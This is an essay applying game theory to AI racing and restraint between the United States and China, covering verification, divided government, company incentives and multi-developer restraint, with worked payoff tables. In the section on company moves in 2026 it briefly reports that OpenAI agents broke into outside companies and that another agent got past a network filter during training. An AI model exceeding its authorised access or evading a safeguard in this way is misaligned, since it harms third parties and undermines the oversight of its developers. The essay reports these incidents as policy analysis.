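RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview with RAND vice president Jim Mitre, covers two of the best-known proposals, which could fail in opposite ways. An American "Manhattan Project" for AGI makes sense if the aim is to lead, but might spur China to race. A moratorium guards against an AI that escapes control, but might let China or another country race ahead. A crash programme gives up the better outcome if the game is a stag hunt, while unilateral restraint invites exploitation if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

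How costly is each mistake? Suppose the rival can see what a country does before it chooses, so that a stag-hunt rival copies it and a prisoner's-dilemma rival always races. Suppose also that inspectors take a quarter of the period to catch a cheat, after which both sides race. With T = 5 in the stag hunt and T = 7 in the prisoner's dilemma, the country gets:

| Policy | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
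|---|---|---|
| Race | 3 | 3 |
| Hold back whatever happens | 6 | 1 |
| Hold back until inspectors find cheating | 6 | 2.5 |

Unconditional restraint is better than racing if the chance of a prisoner's dilemma is below 60%. Restraint with inspections is better than racing if that chance is below about 86%, so a government can be quite pessimistic about its rival and still prefer restraint with inspections to racing. This second result depends on detecting cheating quickly. If a few months' head start decided the outcome, the country would get a payoff of 1 instead of 2.5, and inspections would add nothing.

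Several proposals follow this logic. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that wouldn't require the two governments to trust each other. Katzke and Futerman expect such inspections to be feasible for superintelligence, because a project would need huge, conspicuous data centres. They are much less hopeful about AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They admit that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make superintelligence projects hard to spot too.

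A government can also change the payoffs. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will never agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. If a deal froze the American lead, China's payoffs would resemble those of a deadlock, in which mutual racing is better than mutual restraint. With the deadlock payoffs T = 4, P = 3, R = 2 and S = 1, a penalty of more than 2 for racing would make restraint China's better choice whatever the United States did. The same penalty would be enough in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma above.

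So a large enough threat works under all three diagnoses if the other side believes it. But it could do harm in a stag hunt, because China might take the threat as evidence that the United States wants to keep its lead, and become less confident that Washington would also hold back.

Frelinger and Mueller favour resilience, a less ambitious remedy, and also want the United States to prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. If such measures raised S, the payoff from holding back alone, from 1 to 2, the confidence needed to hold back in the stag hunt would fall from 67% to 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing would still be the better choice, but misplaced trust would lower a country's payoff by 1 instead of 2. If resilience raised P, the payoff from a mutual race, by the same amount as S, the benefit for cooperation would disappear.

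In RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), Matt Chessen examines seven strategies, including moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each rests on unresolved assumptions and can fail in its own way. He recommends that the United States keep its options open, because committing too early or too late closes them off. That is sensible advice for a government that doesn't know which game it is in, but a rival can't easily distinguish a country that is keeping its options open from one that is racing. If the rival is a cautious country in a stag hunt, it may respond by racing.

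## Whose preferences does a country's payoff represent?

Every matrix so far has given the United States one set of payoffs and China another, but several people and offices usually share a government's decisions, and they may want different things. In November 2026 President Trump said that one of his cabinet secretaries "wants to be friendly with China" while another "wants to have a blowup with China". He thought both positions acceptable, according to Notizie.it's *Nvidia, Cina e chip Ai*. The payoff for "the United States" might represent either secretary's preferences, Trump's, or a compromise that nobody fully shares.

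### Three explanations of one decision

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the 1962 Cuban missile crisis three times, each with a different model of government.

- In the rational actor model, a government is a single mind that chooses whatever best serves its goals. Two-player matrices all work this way.
- In the organisational process model, a government's actions are the output of large organisations following routines. Soviet crews in Cuba, for example, laid out their missile sites in the pattern they used at home, which helped American analysts to recognise them.
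- In the governmental politics model, a decision comes out of bargaining between officials with different jobs and different amounts of influence. The result may be something none of them wanted at the start.

All three fit what happened to American chip controls in November 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted American chips in overseas data centres.

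The rule can be read as a rational act that showed resolve just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) partly describes it that way.

The organisational picture is more complicated. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case passed to the Justice Department. Meanwhile, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in the Megaspeed case.

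Bargaining among the president's advisers also mattered. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for tighter controls for months while other advisers slowed him down, and he won only hours before the president's plane left. Hindustan Times' *Trump's Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit* adds that Bessent had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to act on Megaspeed. Bessent was also due to discuss AI safety with China's vice premier that week.

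The explanations matter to Beijing because they affect how long it can expect the rule to last. A rule that reflects a settled national interest should last, but one that reflects Bessent's temporary influence could be dropped when Lutnick gains the upper hand.

### Leaders who bargain at two tables

Robert Putnam's 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* describes a negotiation as a two-level game in which a leader bargains with a foreign government at one table and with domestic groups at another. The win-set is the set of agreements that the domestic groups would ratify, whether through a formal vote or any other cooperation the deal needs to succeed.

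Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many inspections a year each may make of the other's data centres. China's security services will tolerate at most 10 and the White House would settle for 6 or more, so both would accept any number from 6 to 10. If the Senate insists on at least 9, the range shrinks to 9 or 10. Any deal would then be closer to what American hawks wanted, so a stubborn Senate can help its own negotiators. If the Senate insists on at least 12, there is no deal, even though both leaders would have signed one.

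Putnam also distinguished deliberate cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a leader signs an agreement in good faith but can't win domestic approval for it. A payoff matrix shows both as a choice to race.

A US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all vote, and Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027. A president can avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, but the next president can drop it. Binding limits on American companies would need a statute. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 House Democrats, so the party would be up to 31 votes short in the House.

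Here the negotiator may be harder to satisfy than the voters. Wiblin, who favours strong AI legislation, says Trump firmly opposes binding rules, while 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. A matrix built on the median voter's preferences would probably look more like a stag hunt than one built on the president's. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their own model leaves out a related game, in which the party in power tries to keep the presidency, with an election every four years.

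Even if the president and AI companies wanted a slowdown, they might need Congress to act. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown by AI companies as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing legal protections cover it only partially.

### A government with no ranking at all

A divided government might still have a ranking, perhaps the one that most of its members support. But majorities don't always produce one. Suppose three agencies are choosing between racing, open-ended talks and a verified limit on AI development:

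| Agency | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | race | talks | verified limit |
| Commerce | talks | verified limit | race |
| Intelligence | verified limit | race | talks |

The defence department wants a lead and considers talks less harmful than a limit. The commerce department wants calm and trade, and a race would ruin both. The intelligence agency trusts only what it can check, so it prefers a race to talks without inspections.

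Defence, intelligence and commerce vote on two options at a time, and the majority wins. Defence and intelligence choose racing over talks, defence and commerce choose talks over a limit, and commerce and intelligence choose a limit over racing. No set of payoffs can represent this government's preferences, because racing would need a higher number than talks, talks a higher number than a limit, and a limit a higher number than racing.

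The order of voting then decides the policy. If the agencies first vote between racing and talks, racing wins and then loses to the limit. If they first vote between talks and the limit, talks win and then lose to racing. The option introduced last wins, so whoever sets the agenda chooses the national preference.

Cycles like this, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, are uncommon in groups this small. With three voters and three options, 1 in 18 possible combinations of rankings produces one. If the options run from least to most restraint, a cycle can occur only if at least one voter ranks the middle option last. If the intelligence agency preferred talks to racing, talks would beat both alternatives and the government would have a stable first choice.

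Cabinets don't usually vote, but Congress does, and a president who listens to different advisers in different months can cycle through the same options without a vote.

Each player in Harsanyi's games knows its own payoffs, but a divided government may not, and this makes its actions even harder for a rival to predict. Chinese spies could read every memo in Washington and still not know what the US government will do, because its officials have not yet agreed.

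### Who decides in the United States

The White House has been divided over AI for most of the past year. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026 by a former White House staffer, says that a draft order leaked about seven months earlier called the risk of an AI catastrophe a "purely speculative suspicion". By June the administration had set up a testing programme for frontier models and revoked public access to an Anthropic model on security grounds. In September, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was urging other countries to follow its lead on AI while its own officials disagreed. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials were meeting almost daily to plan guardrails. The next month Trump assigned a new task force to reconcile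 what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) called "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

Regulators and security agencies compete over who should examine AI models. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) lists the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence as possible reviewers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already existed to evaluate AI systems, but industry sources said the administration had sidelined it.

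State legislatures introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade association's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December Trump still ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The division isn't simply between the parties. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes a Republican legislator from Utah who opposes a broad federal override.

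| Body | What it has recently pushed for | What it can do without the others |
|---|---|---|
| White House | summits with Xi, conditional chip sales, no binding limits on development | license exports, sign executive agreements, veto bills |
| Congress from January 2027 | tighter chip controls, hearings on AI companies | investigate, withhold money, refuse to ratify |
| Regulators and security agencies | a role in reviewing new models | test, delay, grant or refuse licences |
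| State legislatures | safety protocols, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | bind developers until Congress or a court stops them |

Congress also has internal rivalries. Lau and colleagues note reports that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. In *AI After The Midterms* (2026), Jones Walker expects two years of friction, with Congress able to investigate, delay and decline but probably not to enact a different policy over the president's objection.

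### Who decides in China

Far fewer disagreements become public in Beijing, so outsiders can easily assume that officials agree. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy decisions, found that officials bargain constantly. A ministry can't give a province orders because the two have the same formal rank, so disputes drag on until somebody senior steps in. Lieberthal later called this "fragmented authoritarianism".

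In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding similarly argued that China's central government guides the country's AI effort, but that ministries, local governments, companies and laboratories pursue their own interests. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, complains that Washington still often sees a single state-directed actor when Chinese companies are competing fiercely with one another.

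China's central agencies have different priorities. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules that would have made developers of generative AI responsible for the accuracy of their training data. In July seven agencies, including the state planning commission, issued the final version, which asked developers to take effective measures to improve the data. The regulator is both a party and a state body, since it serves as the office of a commission that Xi chairs. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, the same month Washington agreed to let sales resume and while Chinese developers were still keen to buy it.

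Local governments constrain Beijing in a different way. They subsidise data centres and AI companies to attract investment. In July 2025, Xi publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. If Beijing agreed to an international limit, some provinces would have to give up projects they had paid for.

It isn't obvious which Chinese body a foreign AI safety institute should contact. Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, describe China's counterpart as a network of existing institutions whose main job so far has been to represent China abroad rather than test models at home.

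China is still less divided than the United States. It has no opposition party waiting to take power, and its legislature will not refuse to ratify what Xi signs. In *High Wire* (2024), Angela Zhang argues that regulators tend to leave technology companies alone until the top leaders signal displeasure, and then compete to look tough, as they did in the crackdown on internet platforms that began in 2020. On this account, China acts most like a single player when its leaders care about an issue, and less like one when their attention moves on.

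### Restraint when a government can't see its own industry

Most two-country models skip all this and assign each state its payoffs at the start. Gan, for instance, takes national payoffs as given and counts the cost of monitoring an agreement purely in resources. Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon's RAND model, published in October 2026 in *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, includes some domestic politics. In the first stage, each government decides how strictly to supervise its own AI companies, beyond what domestic needs require. In the second, the states repeatedly choose among complying, racing openly and cheating in secret, and neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

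A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the stages connect. Take the prisoner's dilemma payoffs T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, and pay them in every period. AGI arrives in each period with probability h. A secret cheat gains T − R = 1 now. With probability q the rival notices, and then both race from the next period on, which costs the cheat R − P = 1 in every period that remains. On average (1 − h)/h periods remain after the current one. Compliance therefore pays if q(1 − h)/h is at least 1, which means

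q ≥ h / (1 − h).

| Chance that AGI arrives in each period | Detection needed | Detection needed if the cheat expects to bear 0.5 of extra danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 6% |
| 25% | 33% | 17% |
| 40% | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 60% | no level is enough | 75% |

Two of RAND's findings appear in the table. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, because a state has less to gain from cheating if it shares the danger it creates. Verification deters less as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish cheaters. Once AGI seems imminent, only penalties that take effect after AGI exists can still deter cheating, and RAND recommends preparing them early.

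The first stage determines q. Let h be 25%, so that restraint needs a 33% chance of detection. Suppose a rival would catch a cheat 10% of the time if the cheat's government imposed no extra oversight on its industry and 50% of the time if it did. Restraint then works only if both governments impose oversight. AGI takes four periods to arrive on average, so restraint is worth 12 to each state and racing is worth 8. If oversight costs 1, the payoffs are:

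| | B imposes oversight | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A imposes oversight | 11, 11* | 7, 8 |
| A doesn't | 8, 7 | 8, 8* |

This is a stag hunt, even though the underlying rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government should build the institutions if it is at least 25% confident that the other will. If oversight lowers its payoff by 3, it needs to be at least 75% confident. RAND similarly found that mutual doubt can block restraint.

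An arrangement needs the consent of the more reluctant state. If oversight costs A 1 and B 5, B would get 7 from the arrangement and 8 from racing, so it refuses. If A paid 2 of B's costs, each would get 9. This is the reasoning behind RAND's suggestion that a country consider helping its rival build oversight, through technical assistance or shared monitoring platforms.

The obstacles are political as well as financial. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint and says that great powers may find intrusive inspections politically unacceptable. It also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

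RAND's most important result for the unitary assumption is that a state can't prove it is complying if it can't see what its own AI industry is doing. If Washington sincerely agreed to a limit but kept no register of large computing clusters, American officials could only repeat what companies had told them when Chinese inspectors asked who had trained what. According to Hatheway, private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. The former staffer who writes Hyperdimensional says that senior officials fired CAISI's new head within days of hiring him and reportedly ordered its staff to stop work for much of the spring's security scare, without even talking to other agencies. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year.

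RAND's model still treats the choice of oversight as a single country's decision, but in the United States the White House, Congress and the states are fighting over that choice. State laws that require audits and incident reports would create some of the records a foreign inspector might ask for. If the Justice Department gets the courts to strike down these laws and Congress doesn't replace them, the United States will find it harder to show that it is keeping an agreement.

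### When one player per country is good enough

It can be reasonable to model a state as a single player. Kydd does this for most of *International Relations Theory* and relaxes the assumption in one chapter on domestic actors. Kydd observes that many international events are bilateral and that the two national leaders are the most important decision makers in them. Other groups matter through their influence on the state's preferences. David Lake and Robert Powell, in *Strategic Choice and International Relations* (1999), regard the choice of actor as a practical matter, so a theorist can treat a state as one player for one question and split it up for another. The simplification is useful when one body controls the decision.

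Stephen Krasner made a version of this point against Allison in 1972, arguing that presidents choose the officials who supposedly constrain them and can overrule those officials on anything they care about. Trump's remark on the chip dispute, that he understood both sides "and I'll make a decision", supports Krasner.

The assumption works less well where leaders also face serious threats at home. According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, a well-known game-theoretic model of war predicted conflict fairly well in Europe but was worse than useless in the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa. The post suggests that the model failed there because it left out civil conflict, which is a far greater risk than interstate war in both regions. This explanation is plausible, but the regional pattern alone does not confirm it.

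In AI governance, whose preferences a country's payoff represents depends on the decision. A president can approve chip exports, open an emergency line to Beijing or order sabotage of a foreign data centre more or less alone, so a two-player game between leaders is a reasonable start for analysing any of these. But a president cannot deliver a lasting slowdown alone, because it needs inspectors, money from Congress, companies that comply and successors who keep the promise.

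This gives racing an advantage that the matrix doesn't show. American companies already race without asking anyone, whereas restraint needs several bodies to act. In the stag hunt, Beijing should hold back only if it is at least 67% confident that the United States will. If American restraint depends on three bodies, each independently 85% likely to do its part, the chance that all three do is only 61%, so Beijing should race even though it thinks each body is likely to cooperate.

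Divided government can also make a promise more believable once it has been made. Repealing a federal limit on AI development would take both houses of Congress and the president, or enough votes to override a veto. A White House that wanted to cheat would also have to hide it from committee chairs who can issue subpoenas.

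## What changes when AI companies are players themselves?

RAND's two-country matrix leaves companies out, but in 2026 they made many of the important moves themselves, sometimes against their government's wishes.

### Who moved in 2026

Until February, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped the promise on 24 February. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". By June Anthropic had replaced an unconditional promise with one that applied only if every rival slowed down too, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. A conditional promise makes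 sense for a player in a stag hunt. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma also gives up nothing by making one if at least one rival is sure to race, so we can't tell from the promise which game Anthropic thinks it is in.

OpenAI paused work for a different reason, the behaviour of its own software, which is not a player in any of the game matrices. After its agents broke into outside companies in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026), a post by the company, adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got past a network filter during training, OpenAI paused most tool-using work with its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India.

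The "Pacing the Frontier" petition came from employees, who addressed Washington. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up their phrase in September and proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law stands in the way.
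- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to giving evaluators access immediately, without waiting for other companies. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, while Elon Musk expected research to continue but thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. So two rival companies agreed on the one step that didn't require government action, but they seem to have carried it out only partly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, says evaluators haven't received full employee-like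 access because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

Nvidia, which supplies chips to the other signatories, signed the White House accord of 29 September, while Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. There is no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so companies can choose examiners who suit them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished.

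In November Anthropic again acted alone, delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass humans (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026), but they didn't offer a matching delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It accepts that there was probably some delay, since Anthropic also disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

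| Move | Who moved | Who responded | Could a US–China matrix represent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause promise dropped, February | Anthropic | outside critics | No, its closest rivals are American |
| Petition, July | employees | Amodei, who adopted its phrase | No, employees aren't players |
| Training pauses, August and September | OpenAI | nobody needed to | No, the cause wasn't a rival's choice |
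| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September | Anthropic | OpenAI, Trump, Chinese state media | Only the hostile reactions in both countries |
| White House accord, September | Trump and six companies | no foreign government | No, all the parties are on one side |
| Training delay, November | Anthropic | OpenAI | Only as a small loss of the American lead |

A US–China matrix for September would show two countries racing but leave out that the leading companies on one side had asked to slow down.

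### When a regulator and a company take turns

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) models the interaction between a regulator and a company as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and responds. The leader chooses its best move given the response it expects.

In their notation, the company chooses a strategy π, which determines how its AI scores, μ(π), on six measures such as robustness and privacy. The regulator chooses rules ω, which impose a cost c(μ, ω). The company maximises its return J(μ(π), c(μ, ω)), and the regulator minimises its loss L(μ(π), ω). If the regulator leads, its problem is:

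minimise L(μ(π\*(ω)), ω) over ω, where π\*(ω) is the company's best response to ω.

If the company leads, it maximises J in the knowledge that the regulator will answer with its own best response, ω\*(π).

Zhang and colleagues want companies to lead in ordinary civil uses such as shopping recommendations, where mistakes are cheap and regulators can't foresee what firms will invent. They want the regulator to lead in medicine, driving and military uses, and for any AI above some threshold of capability. They give no worked numbers, but a small example shows why the order matters. The regulator's payoff comes first:

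| | Company tests fully | Company rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Light rule | 4, 3 | 0, 4 |

If the regulator leads, it expects the company to test under a strict rule and rush under a light one, so it chooses the strict rule and the payoffs are 3 and 2. If the company leads, it expects the regulator to answer rushing with a strict rule, leaving the company with a payoff of 0, so it tests fully. The regulator then chooses a light rule and the payoffs are 4 and 3, which is better for both than when the regulator leads.

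This is a respectable argument for self-regulation, but it requires a regulator that would actually impose the strict rule on a company that rushed. The company must also be unable to start rushing once the light rule is in place, because that would raise its payoff from 3 to 4.

Both conditions looked weak in 2026. An early draft of Trump's executive order on frontier models required 90 days of testing. The version he signed in June asked companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's policy change in February showed how easily a company can withdraw a promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider laboratories' safety commitments worthless.

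Zhang and colleagues treat who leads as a design choice. In practice, a regulator leads only if it acts before the company, and American companies had been training and releasing frontier models for years before the June order.

### A race inside a race

Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had cancelled an earlier signing of that order because he didn't want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China. The domestic game therefore depends on the international one, and vice versa.

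Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If that is about right, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. A delay that would do the country little harm could therefore seriously weaken one company's position.

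Suppose the two countries are in the stag hunt from RAND's model with c = 3, so an agreement to hold back is stable between the governments. Let one unit of payoff be worth $1 trillion.

Now add two American companies, X and Y:

- Each earns $500 billion if both keep to the agreed limit.
- A company that evades the limit alone takes $300 billion of business from the other. This doesn't change the American total.
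- If either evades, Beijing finds out and races too. America's payoff falls from 6 to 3, a loss of $3 trillion, and each company bears 5% of it, or $150 billion.

In billions of dollars, the companies' payoffs are:

| | Y complies | Y evades |
|---|---|---|
| X complies | 500, 500 | 50, 650 |
| X evades | 650, 50 | 350, 350* |

Companies X and Y are in a prisoner's dilemma, although their governments are in a stag hunt. Each company does better by evading the agreement whatever the other does, so both evade and the agreement collapses, even though neither government wanted to race. A company that evades while the other complies earns $150 billion and costs its country $3 trillion. Evasion would be even more tempting if there were a good chance that Beijing would never find out.

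A company that bore more than 10% of the national loss would comply if its rival did, because its share of the loss would then exceed the $300 billion it could gain by evading. Otherwise the government has to supply the incentive through penalties. An expected penalty above $150 billion makes complying worthwhile if the rival complies, and one above $300 billion makes it worthwhile whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all evaders, the actual penalty has to be twice the expected one.

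Both companies would welcome a law that bound them equally, since each would get $500 billion instead of $350 billion. This may explain why Amodei lists coordination among democratic countries' companies before coordination with China. His proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would leave the domestic ranking roughly as it is. But if Chinese developers didn't wait, the delays could, at worst, use up a six-month national lead over two or three generations of models.

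### Companies that reach across the border

In the example, each company stays on its own side, but many real companies use the other side's models. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, Airbnb reportedly uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer service, and the coding application Cursor and the delivery company DoorDash also use Chinese models. He cites an estimate that open Chinese models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Chinese researchers also reach American models through overseas proxies. An American ban on Chinese models would therefore hurt the American companies that use them, and a payoff for "the United States" has to include that loss.

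Companies also lobby over the rules of the AI race. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei supports limits on chip exports to China and stronger protection against model theft. A company that asks its government to slow everyone at home and hold back rivals abroad is trying to change two games at once, one among domestic companies and one with foreign rivals.

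Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, can directly change the payoffs between states. In RAND's terms, it raises B, the payoff for coming second, because the follower gets the leader's model almost free. Like a promise to share the prize, this can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but a single company could do this without either government choosing it. But published weights may also make misuse easier, and nobody can recall them.

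### Why companies might cooperate on safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a company which cuts safety spending to move faster pushes its rivals to do the same. All of them may end up in the same positions in the race, but with riskier products. Drug companies also compete on speed, but regulation, liability and market pressure stop them from cutting safety below a certain level. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI.

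Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which all companies would gain if all cooperated, but each believes it is better off defecting. An older definition requires defection to be better whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Their definition requires only that defection look better given what a company expects the others to do, so it also covers a stag hunt in which the companies don't trust each other to cooperate.

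They list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a quantity in the matrices above. Trust corresponds to p, the probability that the others will hold back, and the other four factors correspond to the four payoffs.

| Factor | In the matrix | Conduct in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p is high | OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay |
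| Shared upside | R is high | companies say they want time for safety work |
| Low exposure | S is not too low | Anthropic gave rivals' progress as its reason for dropping the pause promise |
| Low advantage | T is not too high | rivals close together, with share sales to prepare |
| Shared downside | P is low | the July break-in made a common danger visible |

The 2019 paper's suggested remedies include opening AI development to more oversight, and embedded evaluators are a serious attempt at that. But to "cooperate" in the paper means to maintain a reasonable level of investment in safety, which companies can do while still competing hard on research. A slowdown is more demanding because it restricts the research itself. Companies' behaviour in 2026 fits this difference. OpenAI copied the embedded evaluators, while Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November,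 according to Freedom Bunker. Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, had supported Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto. The releases are compatible with Amodei's proposal, but Google does not appear to be holding back.

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. If he is right, safety brings a commercial reward that raises R and S. The evidence is his account of his own company, and thezvi replies that Anthropic also speeds up the race by trying to lead it.

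Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so strict rules in one country might lead other countries to compete for them with laxer rules. They also noted that the first-mover advantage they had assumed may not exist, since in many industries later entrants do better by learning from the leader.

### Governments can still compel companies

Governments still have some control over their AI companies. In June the US government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company on security before allowing them back, according to Fortune (2026). MacCarthy calls this a de facto licensing regime, in which officials decide which models go to the public and which only to approved users. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate early versions of their models, according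 to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Governments can also influence companies through procurement. The Defense Department and other agencies already ban Chinese models from government systems.

China has similar powers. MacCarthy writes that it is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users, and that it can adapt its existing review of AI-generated content to block unsafe models. The authorities have already told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models.

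For decisions about release and export, then, each government can act much as a two-country matrix assumes. Export controls could even provide the penalty required in the nested example, since losing the right to sell a leading model might cost a company more than any fine a court would impose.

Their weakness is that a ban on release takes effect after the company has trained the model, and the company may still use it internally to build the next one, which is what Amodei most wants to slow. The American government has also used its powers mainly to protect security and the national lead. Its framework for evaluating models is voluntary and unpublished, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling". Beijing can't treat secret rules as a promise of restraint, even if Washington enforces them firmly.

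## What changes when there are more than two players?

The AI race has far more than two players if companies are counted. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all build large models in the United States, and several Chinese developers are close behind. With more developers, each gains less by rushing alone, but collective restraint depends on more of them.

### From two developers to n

In the running example, first place is worth 8 more than second (A − B = 8), and a country that accelerates alone wins 75% of the time, so it is three times as likely to win as its cautious rival. Suppose instead that n equally matched developers compete for a single first place, and that a lone accelerator is still three times as likely to win as each cautious rival. (RAND's study stops at two countries, so this extension and its numbers are only an illustration.) The lone accelerator wins with probability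 3/(n + 2). If it had held back like the others, it would have won with probability 1/n. Its gain from accelerating is therefore

(A − B)(3/(n + 2) − 1/n) − c,

where c is still the cost that everyone bears if anyone accelerates.

| Developers | Gain before subtracting c | Chance that all rivals hold back, if each does so with probability 95% | Confidence needed in each rival when c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
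| 2 | 2.0 | 95% | 67% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 81% | 86% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 63% | 89% |

Adding a third developer slightly raises the gain from accelerating alone, to 2.1, but the gain falls as more developers join. With c = 1, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma for up to 12 developers and becomes a stag hunt at 13. With ten developers, a lone accelerator gains only 0.2, while the group loses 10 in total.

Restraint is still difficult despite the smaller temptation, because a single defector is enough to bring on c. If each of nine rivals independently holds back with probability 0.95, the probability that all nine do is only about 0.63. With c = 3, a developer needs to be 89% confident that each of its nine rivals will hold back, compared with 67% when it has one rival.

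These figures assume that the rivals decide independently. If a law bound all ten, they would probably hold back together or race together, so trusting nine rivals might be little harder than trusting one.

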